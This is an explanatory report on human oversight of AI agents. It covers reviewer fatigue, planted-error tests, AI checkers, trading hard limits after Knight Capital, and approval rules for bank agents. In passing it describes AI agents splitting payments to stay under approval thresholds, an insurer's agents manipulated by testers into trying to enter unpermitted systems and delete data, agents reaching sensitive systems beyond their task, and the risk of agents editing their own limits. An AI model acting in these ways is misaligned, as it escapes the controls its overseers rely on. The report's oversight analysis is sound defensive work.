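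Some reviewers never have a real chance to disagree. If checking a case properly takes 20 minutes, one person can check 21 in a seven-hour day, and a queue of 200 leaves about two minutes for each. Reviewers need the relevant information as well as time. An officer who sees only HMRC's flight data cannot discover that the passenger was in hospital, however carefully they read it. Reviewers' authority to override the system can also be weaker than it looks. Some American agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for every override. Green thinks this safeguard is worth testing, but it makes agreeing with the system less work than disagreeing. The experts in EduPanel often recognised a faulty AI rating and left their own rating unchanged.

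### Fatigue from frequent approvals

The best data on approvals come from programming, where agents may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, accepted 93% of permission requests in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if only 3% were bad, so these rates do not prove carelessness. To measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, a tester must know which requests contain errors.

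Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers do programming work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one of the AI agent's permission requests showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated checker, a second AI that examines each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

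Anthropic was testing its own product, which it was about to make the default. The testers also had no code or data of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than a bank employee approving a transfer. But the planted command was clearly dangerous, while most wrong benefit decisions look ordinary. At a catch rate of 17%, a £25 check on a payment stop would save £34 on average. At 5% it would save £10, less than the check costs. A £25 check allows more thought than a click, so the tax office may achieve a higher catch rate.

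In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents approved 27.9% of it at the start and 42.4% at the end. Their requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The agents may have improved in the meantime, and the reviews took longer over time, which weakens this as evidence of fatigue.

Many users respond to frequent permission requests by turning them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks disabled. An earlier Anthropic study, described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.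 Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

Independent data in *SWE-chat* (2026) show that users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of Claude Code's turns. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%, a much smaller share than Anthropic had found, so its questions are a weak substitute for human approval. Watching and stepping in suits programming because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of the code, but a benefit office cannot undo a missed rent payment in the same way.

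People pay more attention when they have something larger to judge. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work, compared with 3% of its requests to run single commands. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than errors, but the difference suggests that an institution may get more from having people approve a few whole plans or cases than many small steps.

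Asking for fewer approvals can be safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that when each request tires the reviewer, escalating only some actions is safer than escalating all of them. Suppose the payments agent proposes 250 stops a day, five of them wrong, and a reviewer who checks them all catches 20% of the errors, or one. If a screening rule picks out 50 stops that contain four of the five errors, and the reviewer catches 70% of those, the office prevents almost three. These catch rates are invented, and the gain depends on the screening rule. Choosing what to escalate is also partly a matter of opinion. When people labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, their agreement was moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

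Supervising an agent may also erode a reviewer's skill over months or years. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "irony of automation", that the more a system does, the less practice its operators get at handling its failures. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to AI agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and training then favours confident summaries that are easy to skim. Studies of other automated systems give some support for the loss of skill, but the feedback loop is a hypothesis.

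### Is a supervised agent still safer?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reviewed agent products and research and sorted the benefits and risks by the values they affect, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They conclude that risks to people increase as people cede more control to an agent. Small errors spread through later steps, wide access to other systems exposes more data, and an outsider who hijacks the agent can do more with it. They find no clear benefit of full autonomy that outweighs these risks, and prefer "semi-autonomous" systems in which people keep some control.

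"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance. An agent that files letters with fixed tools and no approval falls outside that definition, but the paper's general claim that risks rise as people cede control still applies to it. The paper's historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found there was no attack.

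Green doubts that officials can effectively oversee the algorithms they use. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and manuals that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that officials keep discretion, and the strictest require oversight to be "meaningful". He argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. Officials struggle to tell good algorithmic advice from bad, and explanations can increase their trust in wrong advice. Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than officials do, which makes checking it harder than making the original decision.

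Green also objects that oversight rules give flawed systems legitimacy. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their own discretion and the score did not determine the sentence. Green argues that the score is pointless if it is not allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, judges' discretion does not fix its flaws. Oversight also shifts blame down to the staff who use the system. After facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. So did the police chief, who had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

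Green's strongest argument against Mitchell and colleagues is that putting a person into a process does not give that person control. An agent whose approver catches one error in seven is nearly as risky as one without an approver, and managers may trust it with more because it looks supervised. The strongest reply is that Green's evidence comes from oversight that institutions designed badly, which is a reason to design it better. Mitchell and colleagues make this argument in their 2026 paper, which accepts that current oversight often fails and asks developers and employers to give reviewers the time, training and tools they need. A person who can stop an agent may also limit the damage from an error that nobody foresaw.

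The evidence on overrides is mixed. Green reports that staff in Allegheny County, who use a risk score to decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, overrode many of its errors. American judges often override recommendations to release defendants before trial, mostly to detain them, and are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. The people who stopped the missile alarm could consult other warning systems, which suggests one reason some overrides help. A reviewer who sees only the agent's own summary has no other source to check it against.

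Anthropic's experiment supports Green on routine approvals. Its comparison of real sessions does too, but is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated checker. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

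The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Green would require an agency to justify in writing that an algorithm suits the decision, show evidence that any human oversight works, and win public approval before using the algorithm. He does not want to remove officials altogether, but he would allow mainly or solely algorithmic decisions where the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. Mitchell and colleagues would still want people to keep some control over those decisions, which could mean setting hard limits and being able to stop the agent rather than approving each case.

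Institutions may also involve a person for reasons other than catching errors. Safin and Balta cite research in which people found decisions made entirely by AI less fair than decisions in which a human took part. That can justify having an official decide, but an institution should not count the official as a safeguard against errors until it has tested how well the official catches them.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

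Planting known errors in the queue is the most direct test of how well reviewers catch them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends doing this and limiting each reviewer's workload. When the queue exceeds the limit, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss a planted error take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They also suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse it to rate staff.

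A small test can be useful. If the tax office plants 50 wrongful stops among the real ones and reviewers catch 35, it can estimate the catch rate at 70%, with a 95% interval from about 56% to 81%. Checking the planted stops costs £1,250 in staff time. The office can also use the catch rate to correct the agent's apparent error rate. If reviewers instead catch 44% of the planted errors and find 88 real ones in 10,000 stops, the agent probably made about 200.

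The estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. In EduPanel, experts caught 29% of the smallest planted errors and 55% of the largest, so a test full of obvious mistakes would overstate how often reviewers catch real errors. The office must also ensure that no planted stop reaches a real family.

### Changing what the reviewer does

Some designs have reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's. According to *Trusting the Tool*, this reduces over-reliance and leaves a record of both judgements. But the reviewer has to do the whole job, which removes most of the saving the agent was meant to bring. If the method doubled the cost of checking a payment stop from £25 to £50, it would have to raise the catch rate by more than 12.5 percentage points to pay for itself. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may also dislike systems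 that make them think harder. An institution could use the method for its riskiest decisions and for a small sample of the rest.

Sampling gives reviewers time to examine each case properly, but it protects few of the people affected. If 200 of 10,000 payment stops were wrongful, a 5% sample would contain about ten of them. Reviewers who catch 70% of errors would correct seven, and the other 193 would go through. Sampling therefore suits actions that the office can easily reverse, or measuring an agent's error rate. Keeping some cases entirely for staff preserves the skills that reviewers need.

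Reviewing only flagged cases concentrates reviewers' attention, but they never see the unflagged errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for SNAP, the American food-benefit programme. Its main scenario assumes that AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and that staff correct 80% of those, so they fix 64% of the detectable errors. When staff corrected only 60% of the flagged errors, reviewing flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to the study's target, while combining flags with ordinary review brought 24. Even when the AI found every error it could detect, the figures were 21 and 27. The AI cannot detect some kinds of error, and only ordinary review of unflagged cases can find them.

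### A second AI as checker

An AI checker does not tire, and Anthropic's blocked 89% of planted commands regardless of session length. It did worse on real cases in Anthropic's earlier test, where it let through 17% of 52 agent actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The checker also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A benefit agency's checker would face a similar problem in deciding whether a claimant's letter withdraws a claim.

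The information a checker sees strongly affects its verdict. Anthropic gives its checker the user's messages and the agent's actions but removes the agent's explanations, so that they cannot persuade it to approve. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a false claim about an earlier screening could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence itself. AI checkers can therefore defer to earlier results much as people do.

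Adding more checkers helps less when they make the same mistakes, as models trained on similar data tend to do. Two checkers that each miss 20% of errors would together miss only 4% if their misses were independent. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that was worth only about two independent votes. It also describes agents that reviewed 72 student research projects and reliably caught technical, code and data problems, but missed problems of interpretation and context. An office might therefore have an AI check dates and sums and leave questions about circumstances to an official.

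An AI checker also needs to see enough of the evidence. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a model checked drafts against company accounts and could look up one line at a time. It caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The experiment counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Nine lookups therefore take 27 minutes, and a full check saves time on average when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts are wrong. The model checked more when told that errors were more common, but not in the pattern that would minimise the total time spent on checks and missed errors.

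For many institutions, human review is still the largest expense of running an agent. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times by an executive of the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. The estimate put the AI model's usage at 20% to 25%. A bank that wants to save money on such an agent will therefore look first at its reviewers, but it cannot tell how much protection it would lose unless it has measured what share of the agent's errors they catch.

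## Algorithmic trading: automatic decisions within hard limits

Share trading software acts too fast for people to review every action, even if reviewing cost nothing. It decides when to buy or sell, at what price and in what quantity, and sends the order to an exchange without a person's approval. When the American broker Knight Capital lost control of its software in 2012, the software made about 1,500 trades a second. At two seconds per trade, a reviewer would have needed more than a working year to check 45 minutes of trading.

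Most trading software follows fixed rules and is not an AI agent, but it runs at the highest autonomy level, with people only observing. Its reach is also at the highest level, because a firm can usually reverse a trade only by making another at the current market price. Safin and Balta consider that combination the hardest to deploy. Financial regulators allow it if firms enforce limits the software cannot exceed.

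### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. The fullest account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

Knight's order router took each customer's order (the "parent") and sent it to exchanges as one or more smaller "child" orders. A function in the router, called Power Peg, had counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counting step to another part of the router, which left Power Peg unable to stop when the parent order was complete, and they did not retest it.

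In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors that would open on 1 August. The programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. They meant to delete the Power Peg code so that the flag would start the new function. But the technician did not install the new code on one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check.

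From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them, so nobody acted before the market opened at 9:30. Seven servers then handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. From 212 customer orders, the router made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of shares, which it did not own and would have to buy back.

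Soon after the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. At the morning's average rate, Knight passed the account's $2 million limit within about a second, but it had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not show limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The router kept trading while technicians searched for the fault. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

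Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million per minute of trading. It paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement of the market access rule.

### What the rules require

The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* had already been in force for a year when Knight's router failed. It applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange, including on behalf of customers. Their systems must reject any order that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit, has an abnormal price or size, or looks like a duplicate. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these financial checks, so a customer cannot loosen them. Every year the broker must review whether the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with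 the rule.

The European Union's equivalent is Article 17 of MiFID II, its main law on investment markets. According to A&O Shearman's *ESMA announces intention to publish guidance on algorithmic pre-trade controls*, firms must have resilient trading systems with suitable limits that prevent incorrect orders and market abuse. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets out the details, from an algorithm's development to its shutdown.

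Before launch, the firm must test the algorithm in an environment separate from live trading. A person designated by senior management must authorise the launch and any substantial update. The firm must set limits on the algorithm's orders and positions, and on the number of instruments it trades and exchanges it uses. It must also record who made and who approved each material change to the software.

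Once the algorithm is live, every order has to pass automatic checks on price, value and volume, and a separate limit caps the number of messages to the exchange. A throttle disables the system after a strategy has repeated itself a set number of times, until a designated employee turns it back on. Both the trader in charge and a risk function that does not report to that trader must monitor the activity, with alerts within five seconds of an event. The firm also needs a *kill switch* that can cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at once. Each year it must validate its systems and show that they can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months.

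### Which controls would have stopped Knight

| Control | Likely effect on 1 August 2012 |
|---|---|
| Second person checks each installation | Prevents the failure by finding the missed server |
| Test of the new code before launch | None, since the new code worked |
| Price limit on each order | None; Knight had one, but it did not cover these orders |
| Size limit on each child order | Little, because child orders are small by design |
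| Comparison of child orders with their parent | Stops the router almost immediately |
| Firm-wide capital limit that blocks orders | Stops the router when it reaches the limit |
| Throttle on repeated executions | Stops the router after the set number of repeats |
| Alerts to staff | Save time only if staff know what to switch off |
| Kill switch | Limits the loss, depending on how soon someone uses it |
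| Annual review and certificate | None; Knight had both |

Automatic limits on the firm's total position would have worked best. At the morning's average rate, Knight's router would have built up $100 million in unintended positions in about 40 seconds. If a limit had blocked new orders at that point, and Knight had lost the same proportion of its position as it actually did, about 7%, the loss would have been about $7 million.

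Where a check sits in the order process matters as much as what it tests. Knight checked orders for errors before they reached its router, but the router then created the bad orders. The SEC therefore faulted Knight for having no adequate control immediately before orders went to the market.

A kill switch works only if someone decides to use it. Knight's staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and the firm was losing $10 million a minute, so even a short discussion was expensive. Cancelling unexecuted orders does not reverse completed trades, and it stops the losses only if the firm also prevents the software from sending new ones. A capital limit takes effect without anyone having to diagnose the fault first.

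Knight's reviews failed because they mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million, and Knight responded by fixing only that system. In March 2012 its chief executive signed a certificate that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule. This is weaker than certifying compliance, and he did not notice the difference. The certification requirement makes a senior person answerable for the controls, but that person still has to ask whether the controls are the right ones.

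European supervisors now address Knight's fault directly. In its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, expects firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order to catch loops. It also separates "soft blocks", warnings that a trader may override, from "hard blocks", which a trader may not override or avoid by slicing an order into smaller pieces. The guidance followed a review of firms' controls that regulators began after Nordic share prices suddenly crashed in 2022. Most firms had the controls, but their quality varied.

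### Why regulators accept autonomy here

A trading firm can measure its losses almost immediately, because the market supplies prices and EU rules require the firm to be able to calculate its exposure in real time. HMRC, by contrast, needed months of enquiries to learn how many of its Child Benefit suspensions were wrong.

Most of the loss also falls on the trading firm that made the mistake, which gives it a strong reason to set its limits carefully even without a regulator. Knight paid for its error out of its own capital, and within a year its parent company had merged with another trading company. By contrast, when HMRC wrongly suspended Child Benefit, the families bore most of the loss.

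A simple program can cap the losses of even a complicated trading system. It adds up the firm's orders and positions and rejects the next order if the total exceeds a fixed limit. It does not have to judge whether a trade is wise, so the firm can test it far more thoroughly than the trading system. It also catches faults that nobody foresaw, because it responds to the size of the position, whatever the cause.

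Earlier, a one-in-a-million chance of a £50 million loss added £50 to the expected cost of every action. A limiter that reliably stopped losses at £100,000 would reduce that to 10 pence. In general, if a disaster has probability *π* per action and would cost *C*, the limiter caps the loss at *L*, and the limiter itself fails with probability *s* when the firm needs it, the expected cost per action is

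*π* × [(1 − *s*) × *L* + *s* × *C*].

If the limiter fails once in 1,000 disasters, the cost is about 15 pence. If the same fault disables both the trading system and the limiter, *s* is close to 1 and the cost rises back to £50. This is a reason to run the limiter as separate software, controlled by people who do not run the trading.

People make few decisions in this arrangement. They approve an algorithm's launch, set its limits and rule on exceptions. Under the EU standard, a firm may send an order that its controls have blocked only in exceptional cases and for a specific trade. The risk function must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it.

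Having a trader authorise each order does not exempt a firm from the rules either, although ESMA notes that some firms might argue that it does. In ESMA's view, a firm is still trading algorithmically if a computer algorithm determined the timing, price, quantity or any similar feature of the order.

### Harm beyond the firm

Knight's trades also harmed some other investors. In 37 companies' shares, its trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%. Some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones. The $12 million penalty went to the US Treasury, and the order included no compensation for investors. A firm sets its limits largely by its own capital and appetite for risk, so a large firm can stay within them and still disrupt trading in a small company's shares. ESMA recommends that firms measure the effect of their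 orders on the market during the day and adjust their limits, but does not require it.

Limits at individual firms protect the market even less when many systems act together. If 50 firms each allow their software to sell $100 million of shares, the market may have to absorb $5 billion within minutes although no firm has exceeded its limit. The limits could make matters worse if they also shut down the software that normally buys. EU firms must be able to switch off an algorithm without causing disorder, but a single firm cannot know how many others are switching theirs off at the same time.

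Regulators have become more concerned about systemic risk from AI in financial markets. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told members of parliament that the Bank then saw no such risk, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Hall named herding, in which many traders make the same move at once, as a possible risk. In November 2026 the committee warned that autonomous systems reacting to similar information could amplify volatility even if each worked as intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

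The evidence so far consists of reasoning and simulations. The committee thinks AI agents have only limited use in systemically important functions at present. In an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, 46% of all respondents had agents that could act within defined restrictions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The Bank told parliament in April that it was testing whether herding could deepen sell-offs (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). It is also working with the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, which studies AI agents as portfolio managers in simulated markets.

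### Agents built on language models

ESMA reports that some market participants already use advanced AI, which can include generative AI, to produce trading signals. Conventional algorithms then turn the signals into orders, often without human intervention. ESMA advises firms to take this into account when they design their limits.

Systems that use language models are harder to test than Knight's router. A program with fixed rules gives the same output for the same input, so a passed test stays valid until someone changes the program or its surroundings. A language model's answers can vary from run to run, so a passed test shows less. ESMA says firms should consider testing again after changes such as retraining a model, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested one. EU rules also require compliance staff to have a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms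 work. ESMA concludes from this that the algorithms should be explainable, which is a demanding standard for a language model.

A hard limit caps the position of even an agent that nobody fully understands, but it applies only to quantities such as price, size and number of orders. Agents that learned to keep prices high together could stay within all such limits. Hall has raised the possibility of collusion between trading agents (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). EU firms must run surveillance for market manipulation, but alerts may not arrive until the next day.

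An agent with broad system access might also interfere with the limiter. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* reports that agents without strict access controls have gained access to sensitive systems while pursuing legitimate aims. ESMA's ban on traders overriding hard blocks should therefore apply to agents too. An agent's credentials must not let it edit the limits or start a copy of itself outside them. In guidance published on 24 November 2026, the FCA told firms to show that they understand how autonomous their systems are and can control the risks in real time and under stress. The FCA holds senior managers responsible even when an outside supplier provides the agent.

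Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in June 2026 that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. She also doubted that firms could rely on a person to approve every action. The Bank is considering a trading kill switch as one response, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). A switch that covered many firms could stop a collective sell-off that no single firm's limits would catch. But someone would have to decide within minutes whether prices were falling because of a malfunction or bad news, and stopping the software would also remove many of the buyers.

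## AI agents in banks and the rules on human approval

A simple program can limit a trading firm's total position, but a bank's decisions about its customers don't add up to a total that can be limited this way. A program cannot halt an agent after a fixed number of wrongful money-laundering suspicions, because nobody knows at that point which suspicions are wrong. Banks therefore leave most of these decisions to people, and regulators have begun to set out when a person should have to approve an agent's actions.

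### How far banks let agents act

On 26 October 2026 the Bank of England and the FCA published a survey of AI in British financial services. According to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 196 firms responded and 86% of them used AI. Of the 105 that answered the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy.

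Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that another 14% planned to deploy agents within a year. Firms were willing to use them for internal productivity, programming and messages to customers. Even counting planned uses, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or initiate payments.

The survey covers only the firms that took part. It also counts firms rather than agents, so a bank with one agent that summarises files counts as much as a bank with hundreds. The ten respondents with the most AI systems had 43% of all reported systems and 62% of those that firms rated as highly material. The survey suggests that few banks use agents to initiate transactions, move money or make investment decisions, although Infosecurity Magazine reports that banks now do so.

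The uses reported at named banks are mostly modest. According to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), NatWest was testing agents that investigate and analyse customers' complaints, and JPMorgan was using agents for back-office work. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, found similar caution internationally. Its draft advice, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (June 2026), reports that banks are quickly adopting AI in operations and risk management but are slower to use it for core financial decisions about customers, partly because they cannot explain the results.

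### Four decisions about one alert

Banks must look for signs that customers are moving the proceeds of crime. Monitoring software flags unusual transactions, such as a run of large cash deposits into a student's account, and an analyst investigates each alert. Most alerts are harmless, so the work is expensive and repetitive. That makes it an obvious job for an AI agent. Each investigation involves four decisions, and an error in each one harms different people.

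| Step | Who bears the cost of an error | Can the bank undo it? | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather evidence | Whoever the next decision affects | Yes, if someone notices | Agent acts alone, with a source for every statement |
| Close the alert | Victims of the crime, and the bank if regulators find out | Yes, but nobody complains | Agent closes simple cases; staff test what it closes |
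| Report the customer | An innocent customer, or victims if the bank fails to report | Hardly | Agent drafts; the bank's responsible officer decides |
| Close the account | An innocent customer | Partly | A person decides, after hearing the customer where the law allows |

To gather evidence, the agent reads account histories, company registers and news reports and writes a summary. This step doesn't change any external system, but its mistakes can carry over into later steps. If the agent attributes a newspaper story about a fraudster to a customer with the same name, an analyst who reads only the summary will probably believe it. If each statement links to its source, the analyst can check the story in a minute. Omissions are harder to check because there is no link to follow.

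A bank can reopen a closed alert at any time, but it has to look for wrongly closed alerts itself because nobody outside the bank will report them. The customer has no reason to object, whether innocent or guilty. The people harmed are the victims of the crime, such as a pensioner whose savings passed through the account, and they don't know that the alert existed.

Banks rarely publish error rates for this work, so the following figures are illustrative. Out of 10,000 alerts, 500 deserve a report. The agent closes 6,000 alerts, including 30 that deserved a report, and passes the other 4,000 to analysts. The agent is right in 99.5% of its closures, but it has missed 6% of the alerts that deserved a report.

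Random checks can easily miss this. If staff re-examine 300 of the closed alerts, there is about a 22% chance that the sample contains none of the 30 errors. A better test is to give the agent 200 old alerts that led to reports. An agent that misses 6% of them would wrongly close about 12. However, the old cases include only the kinds of money laundering that staff recognised, so the test cannot show whether the agent misses the kinds that staff also missed.

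The agent's misses also add to those of the staff. Suppose analysts working alone miss 10% of the 500 cases that deserve a report, or 50 cases. If an agent with a 6% miss rate screens the cases first, it misses 30, and the analysts then miss 10% of the remaining 470, for a total of 77. The combined process finds more cases than the analysts alone only if they use the time they save to cut their own miss rate below about 4%. A bank that cuts its staff in proportion to their workload will not get that improvement.

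British law largely determines who decides whether to report suspected money laundering. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, bank staff take their suspicions to a *nominated officer* at the bank, who decides whether to report the customer to the National Crime Agency. The Money Laundering Regulations 2017 require the officer to consider each internal report in light of the information available to the bank. An AI agent can collect that information and draft the report to the agency, but the officer commits an offence by failing to report when there are grounds for suspicion.

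These rules push banks towards reporting too much. An officer who fails to report risks prosecution, while an unnecessary report has little consequence for the bank. A customer's payment may be delayed without explanation, because telling the customer about the report can itself be an offence. Banks therefore often cannot give the advance warning that HMRC now gives Child Benefit claimants, and the customer cannot correct a mistake. An agent that makes reports easier to write would worsen this imbalance unless the bank also counted the reports that produced no result.

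Closing an account has the most immediate effect on the customer. Wages cannot be paid in, rent and loan payments fail, and another bank may refuse to open an account. Reopening the account a month later does not undo the missed payments. Again, the bank bears little of the loss, so an agent trained to minimise the bank's own costs would close too many accounts.

### The forms of oversight

The tenth of the 12 practices in the FSB's draft concerns human oversight. Oversight counts as meaningful if the people responsible have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. The draft describes six common forms of oversight.

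| Form | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision | Approval of a health insurance claim |
| AI-in-the-loop | Keep control while AI monitors and alerts them | Staff respond to automated alerts |
| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | A chatbot passes frustrated customers to staff |
| Human-in-command | Decide how much autonomy the AI has and set its limits | Highly autonomous agents |
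| Kill switch | Halt or restrict the system | Shutting down a trading algorithm |
| Contestability | Reconsider a result on appeal | A customer challenges a loan refusal |

Only human-in-the-loop oversight guarantees that a person, the "approver" in the five autonomy levels, sees each decision before it takes effect. Like other forms of escalation, human-on-the-loop oversight can miss errors, because a customer who calmly accepts a wrong answer triggers no alert. Customers can contest a decision only if they know about it, which rules out contestability for most money-laundering reports.

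The draft also recommends giving each agent its own identifier and the fewest permissions its task requires. After launch, people who did not build the system should monitor it. Managers should reward staff for the quality of their oversight. A daily target for closed alerts discourages careful oversight, because an analyst who stops to question the agent falls behind.

### Approval for payments

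Under the FSB's draft, a bank should define which actions an agent may never take and which need a person's approval. Actions that need approval include high-risk ones and any step outside the scope that people originally set. For transactions, especially those with customers' money, the draft suggests requiring approval by one or two people above a certain value, giving agents no direct access to payment systems, and keeping an audit trail.

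The draft does not name a value, but the earlier condition for when review pays gives a way to find one. As before, *p* is the error rate, *d* the catch rate and *r* the cost of a check. Let *u* be the share of a wrong payment that the bank cannot recover. A check pays for itself when the payment is larger than

*A* = *r* / (*p* × *d* × *u*).

Suppose a check costs £5, one payment in 1,000 is wrong, reviewers catch 70% of the errors, and the bank recovers half of the money it sends by mistake. A check is then worth its cost for payments above about £14,300. If a second approver catches 70% of the errors that the first one missed, a second check is worth its cost above about £47,600. But two people who read the same screen tend to miss the same things. If the second approver catches only 20% of what the first one missed, the threshold for a second check rises to about £167,000.

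This suggests giving the second approver a different job, such as calling the payee to confirm the account number. Banks also require two signatures so that a dishonest employee needs an accomplice. That reason still holds when an agent prepares the payment, because a sole approver could be dishonest.

A threshold based on value has two weaknesses. First, an agent can stay below it by splitting a payment, perhaps only because smaller payments go through faster, so the limit should apply to the total sent to each payee over a period. ESMA's ban on slicing orders addresses the same problem in trading. Second, harm does not always grow with the amount. A bank can absorb a mistaken £20,000 payment to a supplier more easily than a tenant can absorb a missing £600 for rent.

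Keeping the agent out of the payment system protects against a wider range of failures. The agent prepares a payment, and a person or a separate program with its own credentials sends it. Even if an outsider takes over the agent, it can only propose a transfer. DIGIT's *12 steps to safer AI adoption in financial services* (2026) describes a case study in which a large life insurance company tested its agents. Testers could manipulate them into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. Neither attempt can succeed if the agent lacks the necessary credentials.

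The FSB says banks should also monitor which tools and records an agent uses. An agent that starts querying databases it does not need for its task may have drifted from its purpose, even if every payment it has proposed so far was correct.

### Checking for rubber-stamping

The draft tells institutions to investigate cases where reviewers always approve what an agent recommends, or override it so often that the agent seems badly suited to the work. The approval rate is hard to interpret without the agent's error rate. If 1% of an agent's proposals are wrong and a reviewer catches 70% of the errors, the chance of 500 approvals in a row is about 3%, so such a run is good reason to investigate. If only one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, the same reviewer has a 70% chance of approving all 500.

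Approval rates are more useful for weak agents than for strong ones, but a bank will normally give strong agents more authority. Planted errors work for both, and an anti-money-laundering team can use old alerts with known outcomes.

### From the June draft to the final text

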